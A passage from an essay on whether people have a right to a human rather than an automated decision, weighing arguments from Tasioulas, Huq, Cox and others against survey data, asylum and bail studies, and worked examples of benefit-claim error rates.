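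Since the consultant in the example is human, laundering does not require a machine. An agency could also automate its decisions fully and avoid laundering by printing on every letter that its director chose the software and takes responsibility for the decision, with the director's name and a telephone number. The risk of laundering is a good reason to insist on something like that letter, but it does not show that a person must decide each case.

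### If the machine were a moral agent

Suppose instead that the machine judge could ask itself whether to uphold the law, commit itself to a ruling and answer to the claimant for it years later. Tasioulas's argument from answerability would no longer apply, because it depends on machines being unable to do these things, not on what they are made of. There would also be some reciprocity again, since the machine and the claimant would both be acting for reasons. But they would share a political community only if the machine belonged to one.

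Role-reversibility is a stricter requirement, because a court would have to be able to try the machine and punish it in a way that left it worse off. Susienka's objection might also still apply, because she thinks even a machine capable of taking responsibility would lack a judge's obligations to a defendant. But human judges acquire many of those obligations when they take office, so she would need to explain why a machine could not acquire them in the same way.

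Language models have made this question more pressing since Tasioulas gave the 2021 lecture on which his chapter is based. A model can give reasons for a ruling, respond to an objection and withdraw the ruling if the objection is good, which is more than most litigants get from a judge. But the same model can argue for the opposite ruling just as fluently if instructed to, and the agency may have replaced it by the time the claimant appeals. It is therefore unclear who or what she could hold to the reasons she was given.

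A machine's behaviour in a single case cannot show whether it is a moral agent. In the thought experiment, the machine writes exactly what the judge writes, although only the judge is a moral agent. If legitimacy depends on that difference, courts will need some other test for moral agency in machines.

### Whether people want a human to decide

*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 777 people in the United States. Each participant was randomly assigned a scenario about hiring, mortgage rates, prison sentences or medical insurance premiums. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how acceptable human and automated decision-making were in that scenario. The table gives the percentage who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

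| Scenario | Human | Automated | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8 | 44.3 | 31.5 |
| Mortgage | 72.5 | 46.2 | 26.3 |
| Prison sentence | 45.7 | 32.9 | 12.8 |
| Medical insurance | 49.0 | 48.0 | 1.0 |

The preference for humans was strong for hiring and mortgages, weak for prison sentences, and not statistically significant for insurance. If participants had been reasoning along the lines of premise 2, the preference should have been strongest for prison sentences, where the person has most to lose, but it was less than half as strong as for hiring. The wording may partly explain this, because a company made the decision even in the prison scenario, and participants wrote about its "employees" instead of judges.

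In explaining their ratings, many participants who favoured humans said they expected them to decide better, by noticing an applicant's interpersonal skills or by seeing that a borrower had recovered from past trouble. Others worried about human prejudice and moods. A few comments came closer to Tasioulas's concern, such as one participant's view that "any final decision made by a machine is a bad decision".

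In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) investigated what explains the preference. In two experiments, Americans read about consumer arbitration, bail or sentencing. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the litigant got a hearing, and whether the decision was understandable. According to the news site Innovation Origins, the study involved 6,000 adults, who gave human judges an average of 4.4 out of 7 for procedural fairness and AI judges slightly less. A hearing raised the ratings of both. Participants considered an AI judge that held a hearing about as fair as a human judge who did not.

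In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues found that expectations about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than beliefs about whether the litigant had a voice or the judge understood the litigant's position. This suggests that most people who rated the AI lower expected it to do a worse job. They might not object to a machine that matched a good judge.

Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for a preference for human decision-makers over algorithms. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) attribute it to causes including a desire for control, moral discomfort, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and a tendency to forgive human errors more readily than algorithmic ones. They say the preference appears to be a serious mistake when the algorithm is better at achieving a specified goal. That criticism is fair if people want only accuracy.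 The offenders Dhami studied knew that a human might make more errors, so ignorance about accuracy cannot explain their choice.

Attitudes also differ between groups, but not consistently. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors (2025)* describes a 2024 study by Kim and Peng, who found a general aversion to AI judges in the United States but more approval among racial and ethnic minorities. In Bosri and colleagues' prison scenario, however, participants from minority groups were less accepting of automation, although the difference was barely significant.

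### What public approval can show

The most difficult result for defenders of premise 2 comes from *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). Two experiments with 7,651 participants added a judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. This eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when the judge barely scrutinized the recommendation, although among Black liberals it only narrowed the gap. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a flawed automated process seem legitimate.

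Premise 2 rules out a judge who barely looks at the case, but most of these participants did not mind one. They may have assumed that a person with the final say would step in if something were wrong. Or they may have wanted somebody to blame, and a person can be answerable in that sense without considering the case. Either way, an institution could win public approval by paying someone to sign decisions they had barely looked at.

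Public approval still matters in practice, since people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. Attitudes can also affect what a decision expresses. If nearly everyone in a country regards sentencing by machine as an insult, a government that knows this and uses it anyway is insulting defendants. This objection would disappear if people got used to machine judges, whereas Tasioulas thinks something would be missing however people felt.

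A majority's approval also cannot settle what the state owes a defendant. Most participants in these experiments were judging hypothetical decisions and had nothing at stake. The offenders in Dhami's study are a much less systematic sample, but they were talking about something courts had actually done to them.

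## The case for the better decision, whoever makes it

A claimant who wrongly loses a disability benefit may care more about the mistake than about whether anyone can answer for it. The fact that a human decided her case is little consolation if a machine would have got it right. Some legal scholars conclude that people have a claim to a good decision, and that in principle it doesn't matter who or what makes it.

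Huq makes this case most systematically. He asks what could justify a right to a human decision when the state hands out benefits or uses coercion and the person has something material at stake. Since people choose the data and the target for every machine-learning system, he thinks such a right can only concern when humans are involved. Its defenders must want a human involved after the system has assessed a particular person, as well as while engineers are building it.

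### Four possible justifications

Huq starts with accuracy. People can claim a process that makes acceptably few errors overall, but the law does not promise everyone a correct result. Even the criminal standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt, accepts that courts will convict some innocent people. Where humans and machines can do the same task, Huq thinks the machine will often make fewer errors. He is seriously concerned about errors that fall mainly on one race, but replacing the machine with officials could leave the same imbalance and add more errors.

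The second justification is that people should be able to take part in decisions about them, which some value for its own sake. The closest match Huq finds in American law is a criminal defendant's right to represent himself. But most defendants use a lawyer, and those who don't must still follow strict rules, so he thinks the law protects the choice of who will speak for you more than it protects personal involvement. He also doubts that facing a human is always dignified. An official may judge you in a few minutes, take a dislike to you and discuss your failings in front of strangers, so a welfare claimant might find software less humiliating. The hope of mercy cannot support a right either, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

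People also want to take part in decisions because they know things the decision-maker does not. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems to show that everyone needs a human to appeal to, but Huq replies that people whom the machine correctly refused will appeal too. The reviewer cannot always tell the two groups apart, and who appeals may depend more on wealth or education than on the merits. Reversing a correct refusal can take a benefit away from someone who needs it, and reversing a correct detention can lead to a violent crime. If the background check keeps confusing people with similar records, Huq would rather fix the check for everyone than correct its errors only for those who complain.

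Huq's example of a harmful safeguard comes from the US federal courts, where judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, sentencing differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

The third justification is that the state should give reasons and judge people individually. Huq points out that officials often give no reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, while a machine's designers supply their reasons in advance. He sees no general objection to predicting what a person will do from statistics about others. He accepts that such statistics are worse evidence of what someone has already done, because punishing people on that evidence does not deter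 anyone. But he thinks deterrence is the state's concern, so its absence gives the individual no complaint. That doesn't follow, because the rodeo spectator who paid and still lost in court has a complaint of his own, whether or not the ruling deters gatecrashers. Huq's stronger point is that software can use individual evidence too.

Finally, human decisions might benefit society. They slow the state down, which could be valuable if the alternative is drones that kill without human involvement. They also leave room for the law to develop, and might limit the power that governments and large companies gain from prediction. Huq shares some of these concerns but thinks an individual right to a human decision is a poor remedy, because people acting alone rarely use their rights in ways that shift power, and regular audits would catch flaws more reliably than waiting for someone to object.

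### What Huq's argument leaves standing

Huq shows that several popular arguments cannot justify a general right to a human decision, but his argument does not refute premise 2. Much of his case against participation rests on what American law currently protects, and the law may be wrong. In a footnote he considers the legal scholar T. R. S. Allan's view that the law's moral claim on citizens depends on letting them take part as responsible equals. Huq admits that he may have no complete response and says only that he does not find this view of legitimacy compelling. Anyone who shares Tasioulas's belief in answerability could likewise say that they do not find Huq's view compelling.

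Huq's treatment of Catherine Taylor is also uncomfortable. He says the most pertinent question is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made an error in her case. But someone who can prove an error has a claim to a correction even if the system is excellent. Huq's reasoning comes close to that of the Houston school district, which refused to correct a teacher's score because doing so would affect everyone else's. He could reply that the people whom a reviewer wrongly refuses, or fails to protect, are separate persons too. That is a good reason to design appeals carefully, but not to deny one to a person with clear proof of an error.

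Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. He uses "well calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do. They call a risk score well calibrated if, for example, about 10 percent of the people with a predicted 10 percent risk of reoffending go on to reoffend. Under Huq's proposal, developers must avoid flawed training data and meet the industry's usual performance standards, and the system must respect due process, privacy and equality. He says lawyers still have to work out what those last three demands require.

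He also accepts limits on automation. He thinks machines should not decide where there is too little data, or where no measurable outcome captures what matters. He mentions critics who say nobody has found a good measure of a teacher's contribution. He also thinks machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, which rules out many questions that courts decide.

This last limit may exclude more than Huq intended. He lists welfare decisions among those that machines could plausibly make. Checking whether someone's income is below a threshold involves no ethical judgment, but deciding that a claimant is "able to work" can mean deciding how much pain a person should have to put up with at work. Huq presents the limit as technical, and in 2020 he expected it to last for the foreseeable future. Language models can now discuss moral questions at length, so anyone who wants to reserve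 such questions for humans needs a reason that does not depend on what machines can do.

The law professor Cary Coglianese goes further in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He describes human judgment as another kind of algorithm and asks whether it works better than the digital kind. If machines do better in the ways that matter, he sees at least an initial case against any right to a worse human decision. He notes that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and that customers who have used the service are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. People who wait years for an agency's ruling might also prefer software. Coglianese thinks some people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision.

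The eBay example shows that people can be satisfied with automation when they are arguing over a purchase. It is weaker evidence about disability benefits or detention, where the other party is the state and the person cannot choose to deal with someone else.

### How much human decisions vary

Asylum decisions provide some of the most striking evidence for the better-decision view. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges. In the Miami court, where a clerk assigned cases at random, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another.

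Suppose that the two judges saw similar mixes of cases and that each case had a right answer. If half the applicants deserved asylum, the stricter judge wrongly refused at least 45 percent of all applicants, and the more generous judge wrongly accepted at least 38 percent. A different share of deserving applicants would shift errors from one judge to the other, so the grant rates cannot show which judge was wrong more often. But the two error rates would still add up to at least 83 percentage points, so if the judges heard equal numbers of cases, together they got more than four in ten wrong.

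Asylum grant rates still vary widely between judges in the same city. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from a research project that tracks the immigration courts, reports that individual judges in San Francisco granted between 4.8 and 97.1 percent of claims over about six years. In New York City the range was 2.6 to 92.4 percent. The judges' attitudes explain only part of these gaps, because the figures cover applicants of every nationality and some judges hear more cases from people in detention. The Miami comparison is better evidence because it involves applicants from one country.

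Greater consistency, whether among judges or from software, would not necessarily mean better decisions. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94 percent of the asylum claims they decided in June 2026. Among the 130 judges who had been deciding cases since 2021, three-quarters had become stricter, by an average of 33 percentage points. If every judge refused nearly everyone, the differences between them would almost disappear, but that would not make the refusals correct.

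Psychologists have also found that judges consider less than they think they do. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, describes an experiment on bail by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton in which a rule using only two factors best accounted for the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Irrelevant cues such as tiredness may also influence judges. An official who is supposed to consider all of a person's circumstances may therefore be relying on a few factors and applying them inconsistently.

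### Whether machines do better

Human errors strengthen the case for automation only if machines make fewer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often confuse: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a human, and whether decisions improve when a human uses it. A tool can predict fairly well but still less accurately than judges. It can also predict better than judges and have no effect because they ignore it.

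On the first question, a simple accuracy figure can mislead. If fewer than 5 percent of defendants reoffend, a program that always predicts "no" will be right more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers often use the AUC instead. This is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six tools used before trial. These tools have some predictive power, but they often rank people wrongly. Most are fairly simple statistical formulas, so their AUCs do not show what newer systems can do. The records of reoffending also count arrests or convictions instead of crimes.

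Comparing tools with judges is harder, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A sentence may also serve purposes other than preventing crime, so a judge who imprisons a low-risk offender has not necessarily misjudged the risk.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with both problems in a 2018 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in detail. They chose bail decisions in which the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. They also used the random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges, because people released by lenient judges give some indication of how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. In the researchers' simulation, a machine-learning model could cut crime, mostly failures to appear in court, by up to 24.7 percent, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent. The judges had released people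 with a predicted risk of 75 percent nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 percent. Even a model trained to imitate the judges outperformed them, presumably because it copied their general approach without their lapses.

Other results are less favourable to machines. Using the same data, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes. Replacing judges where they made such mistakes improved decisions, but how much it helped to replace them everywhere depended on the weight given to different errors. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used points system, misclassified defendants more often than judges did and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. On the third question, the first randomised trial in a court found that giving judges the tool's recommendations had no significant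 effect on their error rates.

On this evidence, a carefully built model could probably make some predictions about defendants better than judges do, but many courts use simpler tools that may do worse. None of these studies put a machine in charge of the actual decisions. Nor did they measure how well officials or machines decide claims for disability benefits, which depend on whether someone meets a condition now.

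### A thousand wrongful refusals

Suppose, though, that a machine decides benefit claims better than officials do. An agency has 50,000 claimants who are entitled to a disability benefit. Its officials would wrongly refuse 6 percent of them, or 3,000 people, while the machine would wrongly refuse 4 percent, or 2,000. Both make the same mistakes about people who are not entitled. If the agency insisted on using officials, it would wrongly refuse 1,000 more people.

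Huq mentions that Flint, Michigan, made a choice like this. The city had a machine-learning tool that was very good at predicting which homes had defective water pipes. In 2018 it stopped using the tool under pressure from residents and went back to relying on people, who found defective pipes far less often.

One way to defend the officials is to weigh what everyone gains. If giving 50,000 people a human decision leads to 1,000 extra wrongful refusals, that is one for every 50 decisions. A human decision would then have to be worth at least a fiftieth as much as avoiding a wrongful refusal. If we valued the loss from a wrongful refusal at £5,000, a human decision would have to be worth at least £100 per claimant, and plenty of people might think it is.

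But Rawls and Nozick objected to this kind of sum because it accepts serious losses to a few in exchange for modest advantages to many. Most of the 50,000 would receive the benefit either way, and someone whose claim succeeds has little reason to complain that software approved it. So the separateness of persons, cited in premise 1 to support human decisions, counts against human decisions here.

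A defender of premise 2 could refuse to compare errors and say that the agency owes each claimant a human decision whatever the consequences. This is coherent, but the agency also owes each entitled claimant the benefit. An absolute duty to provide a human decision would hold even if officials wrongly refused half of all claimants. If the duty gives way at some point, its defenders have to compare error rates, as Huq and Coglianese want. Tasioulas already accepts that comparison in principle, and nothing in his argument implies that having a human decide would justify 1,000 refusals.

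The machine may also wrongly refuse different people than the officials would. Suppose 5,000 of the claimants have rare conditions that seldom appeared in the machine's training data. The table gives the number of wrongful refusals under officials alone, the machine alone, and a system that sends only the rare conditions to officials.

| Claimants | Officials | Machine | Rare conditions to officials |
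|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 with common conditions | 2,700 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 5,000 with rare conditions | 300 | 800 | 300 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

If everyone's risk of error fell from 6 to 4 percent, every claimant would have a reason to prefer the machine before knowing the result. But in the table, the risk for people with rare conditions rises from 6 to 16 percent. They could reasonably reject an arrangement that raises their risk to lower everyone else's, especially when the agency could avoid it. Sending their claims to officials and the rest to the machine is fairer and also produces the fewest errors. An agency that knew only the overall rates of 6 and 4 percent would miss both the higher risk to this group and the better arrangement.

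### Who may give up a human decision

The 1,000 claimants who lose out under the officials may never have wanted a human decision, so the agency could let people choose. Under such a system, Dhami could choose an algorithm and the offenders she worked with could choose a human. If 10,000 of the 50,000 claimants chose an official, and their cases were typical, the officials would wrongly refuse 600 of them and the machine would wrongly refuse 1,600 of the others. The total of 2,200 is only 200 more than if the machine decided every case, and the additional risk would fall entirely on people who had accepted it.

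For the choice to be real, the agency would have to tell claimants both error rates and make sure choosing an official did not mean waiting an extra year. It would also have to watch for people with invalid claims choosing the route more likely to pay them by mistake.

Letting people choose between a human and software works less well for detention. If judges are worse than software at recognising dangerous defendants, a defendant who insists on a judge puts other people at risk without their consent. A defendant who prefers the software has a better claim, at least if nobody else is worse off as a result.

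Who can waive the right to a human decision also depends on who holds it. If the agency owes a human decision to each claimant, a legislature cannot waive that right for them merely because most voters prefer automated decisions. A single claimant may not be free to waive it either, on Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

The example assumed that we know which claimants are entitled. Solove and Matsumi question such assumptions in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They call the case for automation the "Awful Human Argument" because it infers from people's failings that machines are better. They accept that people often decide badly, but say that machines decide differently, so the two cannot be compared as better and worse versions of the same thing.

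Their central point is that a prison sentence may have no correct answer against which to judge its accuracy. Whether a defendant committed a crime has a correct answer, even if nobody can discover it, but how long the defendant should spend in prison depends on what punishment is for. Predicting reoffending does not settle the matter, since someone still has to decide how much that risk should count. The chance of reoffending also depends partly on the sentence that the prediction is meant to guide, because prison may introduce an offender to other criminals or provide an education.

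Measuring errors in benefit decisions raises a similar problem. The agency probably found its 6 and 4 percent error rates by having a panel of experts review a sample of files. If a second panel disagreed with the first on 10 percent of the files, the gap between officials and machine could vanish or reverse. And if the developers trained the machine on the first panel's past decisions, its decisions would match that panel's more often than the officials' did. Volokh's test of persuasiveness does not require a correct answer, but his panel of judges may share a mistaken view of disability.

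Still, some answers are better than others even when people disagree about hard cases. Someone can be wrong about whether a claimant missed an appointment, and the two Miami judges cannot both have applied the law well. The objection limits the better-decision argument most where the rule is vague or people disagree about its purpose.

Solove and Matsumi also worry that databases tend to record what people did but not why. A law school that selects applicants by their predicted exam results and salaries will overlook someone who wants to go into politics or low-paid public service. A language model that reads applicants' essays might detect such plans, but the school would still have to decide what it wants from its students.

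Solove and Matsumi add that emotions help people recognise what matters, and that software has none. But emotions can also mislead, as sympathy misled the judges in Posner and Saran's experiment. Showing that emotions improve decisions would require evidence that they help more often than they mislead, and Solove and Matsumi offer none.

Their defence of inconsistency is more interesting. They argue that bias does less harm when decision-makers do not all share it. This helps a borrower a great deal, because she can try another lender if the first one turns her down unfairly, unless every lender uses the same software. It helps an asylum applicant much less, because she cannot choose a different judge.

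### Questions that automation settles too early

Solove and Matsumi emphasise that people disagree about values. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that even one person with complete control over a system could know all the facts and still be unsure what the right decision was, a problem philosophers call normative uncertainty. The title refers to Hercules, the ideal judge imagined by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Cox thinks it is dangerous to build such a judge without knowing what he should do.

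Cox finds two mistaken assumptions in the better-decision argument: that we know what "better" means, and that if we don't, we can simply pick an answer and program it. Picking the answer that seems most likely to be right ignores how much is at stake if it is wrong.

Suppose an agency is unsure whether "unable to work" covers people who are well on some days and bedridden on others. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the law excludes them, in which case paying them would waste a little money, and a 40 percent chance that the law includes them, in which case refusing them would be a serious wrong. If we count the waste as 1 and the wrong as 10, the expected harm is 0.6 from paying and 4 from refusing. The agency should therefore pay, but if it programs in the more likely reading, its software will refuse every one of these claimants.

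Cox adds that picking one view can violate dominance, the principle that we should choose an option that is at least as good as the alternatives on every view and better on some. If paying and refusing were equally acceptable on the more likely reading, software that followed only that reading would have no basis for choosing payment over refusal, even though refusal would be a serious wrong on the other reading.

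Normative uncertainty also weakens the argument that only humans can give people the real reasons for a decision. A judge torn between two readings of the law may sensibly choose the result that is safest under both, then write an opinion that presents one reading as correct. Cox argues that even an honest judge with good reasons can give an incomplete explanation in this way.

A programmer could put the agency's doubts into the software, including the 60 and 40 percent figures and how bad each mistake would be. Cox notes that computer scientists are already working on systems that remain uncertain about their goals and can answer "I don't know". So the problem is fixing the answer in advance, which a rigid manual for officials would also do. Huq sees an advantage in fixing reasons in code, because it commits the state to a general rule and prevents officials from changing their reasons to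 suit the person in front of them. Cox's argument implies that this is an advantage only when we are confident in the rule.

Cox therefore asks how many cases a single choice should cover. A self-driving car has no time to deliberate before a crash, so its designers have to choose a policy for many situations. Courts, by contrast, may exist partly to confront hard questions one at a time. Cox does not claim to have a general answer, and different answers can produce conflicting results.

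One choice can cover every speeding fine, but the disability benefit is different. A language model could consider each claimant's circumstances without a fixed definition of "unable to work". But if an agency used the same model everywhere, the model's first answer about fluctuating illnesses would in effect become the national rule. Hundreds of officials would probably give different answers, and appeals would reveal the disagreement. If Cox is right that such questions should stay open for a while, some disagreement among officials is useful, though that could hardly justify a gap between 5 and 88 percent.

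## When no right is threatened

Detention, benefits and court rulings affect people's rights. But companies and agencies also automate many decisions that threaten nobody's rights, such as which film to recommend. On what we call the permissive view, these decisions need no special justification. A bad recommendation may still deserve criticism, but not because no human made it.

In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, Bhorat defends only a qualified version of that right. He accepts software that makes renewing a driving licence easier, but worries about automation when people need public services or are exercising fundamental rights. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only through the violations of rights and obligations it causes. The article doubts that these rights and obligations apply to algorithms with the same force,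 so it concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a different argument. If secrecy matters only when it leads to such violations, a streaming service wrongs nobody by keeping its method secret.

### What counts as a right at stake

People use the word "right" for several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) explains a classification by the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. You have a privilege to do something if you have no duty not to do it, as when you pick up a shell on a beach. You have a claim if someone else owes you a duty, as your employer owes you your wages. Only a claim can count as a right at stake here. Anyone may apply for a loan, but that privilege does not oblige a bank to lend.

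A driving licence gives its holder a privilege, because it removes a duty not to drive. But if the law requires that anyone who passes the test and pays the fee be given a licence, someone who has done both has a claim to one. So Bhorat's example is harmless only when the software grants the licence.

An interest is something that would make your life go better. If your spouse holds a winning lottery ticket, you have a strong interest in the lottery paying out, but only your spouse has a claim to the money. A preference is an even weaker basis for a right. Some people would rather hear about films from a critic than from an algorithm, but the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* observes that not every personal preference deserves recognition as a right.

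Rights can also be trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a right to fill in a tax return in either blue or black ink. Hardly anyone would suffer from losing that right, while someone with no right to a mortgage may suffer badly from being refused one.

Philosophers disagree about what turns an interest into a right. Interest theorists say that rights serve to make their holders better off. In Joseph Raz's version, you have a right if some aspect of your well-being is a sufficient reason to hold someone else to a duty. Wanting a house is hardly reason enough to make a particular bank lend you its money. But your interest in not losing a loan over somebody else's bankruptcy is probably reason enough to make the bank check its records. Will theorists hold instead that a right gives you control over another person's duty, as when you release a friend from a promise.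 They would also say you have no right to the loan, because the bank has no duty to lend that you could release it from.

The theories disagree about people who cannot exercise such control. Defenders of the will theory struggle to explain how infants or comatose adults can have rights. An accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak or care for himself, so he could hardly have released anyone from a duty. Yet he surely had a claim not to be rejected by a landlord for a crime no court had convicted him of. The interest theory is therefore a better guide to when a right is at stake, though the will theory helps in thinking about consent.

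### Four decisions near the boundary

A subscriber has no right to a good film recommendation. But if the service infers from someone's viewing that they are ill and fills their screen with films about cancer, it may violate their privacy. Having a person choose the films would not help, and might make things worse, because that person would then know about the illness.

The loan applicant's claims are about how the lender decides. For example, the lender must not discriminate or rely on false records. Creel and Hellman note in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that American law also requires lenders to explain a refusal.

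If every such claim puts a right at stake, the permissive view permits almost nothing, because even a streaming service may not discriminate by race. A more plausible test is what the decision-maker owes the person. A benefits agency owes the benefit itself to anyone who meets the conditions, whereas a lender owes an applicant only a fair procedure. The lender can provide that by testing its software for bias, correcting its records and explaining its refusals. A defender of premise 2 could insist that a fair procedure includes a human, but whether it must is the point in dispute.

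Governments often consider how important a decision is, rather than whether it threatens a right. *The right to human decision* lists housing loans and court rulings among the important decisions for which many governments have endorsed human review. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, quotes a European rule that covers any solely automated decision that "similarly significantly affects" a person. This approach protects the homebuyer, but it abandons the idea that rights determine which decisions need a human.

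An automated approval can do harm, even though it seems to give the person what they asked for. It may be a partial refusal. If an agency owes a claimant £120 a week and its software awards her £80, the agency has refused her £40. Approvals can also harm the people who get them, as when software approves a loan for someone who cannot repay it, or threaten somebody else's rights, as when it approves a gun licence for a violent husband.

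Finally, some rules can be applied without judgement. If everyone over 66 gets a state pension, an official handling a 67-year-old's claim can do little more than check a date of birth. The permissive view does not cover this decision, because the state owes the pension and so a right is at stake. A better reason to automate the decision is that it needs no human judgement, and German law relies on a similar distinction.

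An automated decision can still be based on factual errors. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas and colleagues mention the hundreds of British postmasters whom courts convicted of theft or fraud over twenty years because of flawed software. Checking whether a post office's accounts balance takes no discretion, but the software got it wrong and human courts relied on its output.

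### Letting machines approve and humans refuse

Since the argument for a human decision applies mainly to refusals, an agency could let software approve claims and have officials decide the rest. Most claimants would get their money sooner, and only officials could refuse a claim.

The people left waiting may do badly, though. Suppose 1,000 people claim a disability benefit each month. The software approves 700 immediately and passes 300 to officials, who have time to decide 250. The backlog grows by 50 a month, so after a year 600 people are waiting, and a claimant who joins the queue will wait more than two months. They receive no benefit during that time, even though nobody has refused their claims. Many of them will probably have rare conditions, because the software is less likely to be confident about cases unlike those in its training data. The agency could hire more officials, or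 pay people provisionally until an official reaches their case.

When supply is limited, approving one person means refusing another. If a council has 100 flats and its software gives them to the first 100 households that score highly enough, the next household to qualify gets nothing, even though the software never refused it. To avoid this, an official would have to compare the households before the council offered any flats, which would remove most of the time that automation saves.

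A mistaken approval may also harm other people. If software could release defendants but only judges could detain them, a judge would have made every decision to detain. But the software might release someone dangerous whom a judge would have held, and that person's victim never agreed to the risk. Whether the policy is acceptable therefore depends partly on how often the software makes this mistake compared with judges.

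Large employers often do the reverse and use software to reject applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants on how they played online games. Each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications, and the software recommended against 41.8 percent of them. Employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further, so the software in effect rejected about 1,000 applicants per position, and humans chose among the rest. On the permissive view this is acceptable, because the employer did not owe any of them a job.

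### Whether consent is enough

Automation may be acceptable even where a right is at stake if the person waives the right to a human decision. On the will theory, having a right includes the power to release others from their duty, so a claimant can agree to let software decide. Interest theorists can accept that nobody can waive certain rights, such as the right not to be enslaved, but the right to have an official read one's file hardly seems to be one of them. The claimant also keeps her right to the benefit itself, so if the software wrongly refuses her, the agency still owes her the money.

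Consent counts only if it is informed and voluntary, and Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent to automated decisions usually meets either condition. People often do not know that software is deciding about them, and nobody can consent to something they are unaware of. Even if an institution tells them, they may need to understand how the software works, what data its developers used and how the institution uses its output before their consent is informed. Stone and Mittelstadt expect that some people will never understand these things.

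People may not need to understand how the software works to consent to an automated decision. Patients consent to an anaesthetic without understanding how it works, as long as someone tells them the risks and the alternatives. A claimant could likewise make a sensible choice if she knew how often the software was wrong, what information it used and what she could do if it refused her.

The objection that people have no real alternative is harder to answer. A defendant cannot choose another court. Borrowers cannot avoid automated lending if every lender uses it, and a family that wants a public school without an admissions algorithm may find the nearest one too far away. Poor or marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face systems they never really consented to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimise low-risk systems, most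 of which, on the permissive view, did not need consent.

A public agency can offer an alternative to automated decisions by letting claimants choose a human official at the start or ask for one after the software refuses them. The second option would be much like letting software approve claims but only humans refuse them. Applicants to a private lender can usually turn only to other lenders, which may all use the same software.

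### The same refusal everywhere

Creel and Hellman begin by defending something close to the permissive view. They ask what is wrong with an arbitrary decision, such as an employer's choice to interview only people with purple shoelaces. The employer can apply this rule consistently, but the rule does not help it find good workers. An applicant who complains about that assumes the employer owes her a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to believe in such a duty. The employer would wrong her if it rejected her for her race or broke a promise about its criteria, and in criminal justice people do have a claim to accuracy. Otherwise, Creel and Hellman think, a foolish decision by one private company wrongs nobody.

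Barocas and colleagues disagree, arguing that anyone who makes a high-stakes decision owes the people affected some justification, and that being able to try another employer may do little to change this. They expect people to object to an employer who chooses by flipping a coin as well as to one who chooses by looking at shoes. Creel and Hellman reply that people often see lotteries as a model of fairness. Perhaps people feel insulted when an employer asks them to spend a weekend describing their abilities and then judges them by their shoelaces. That comes close to the broken promise that Creel and Hellman already condemn.

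The situation changes when every employer rejects applicants for the same arbitrary reason, such as their shoelaces. Creel and Hellman imagine training data in which the few graduates of Williams College all happened to be terrible employees. A program trained on it might learn to reject everyone from Williams, and if many employers used that program, those graduates would struggle to find work anywhere. The same could happen if employers used different programs trained on the same data. No single employer would have wronged the graduates, but Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone from a whole area of opportunity requires a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and even an accurate rule may not have a good enough one if it only benefits the companies that use it.

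How serious this is depends on how much of the market uses the rule and how important the opportunity is. If every streaming service used the same software, subscribers would miss a few good films, but a director whose films it never recommended could lose their career.

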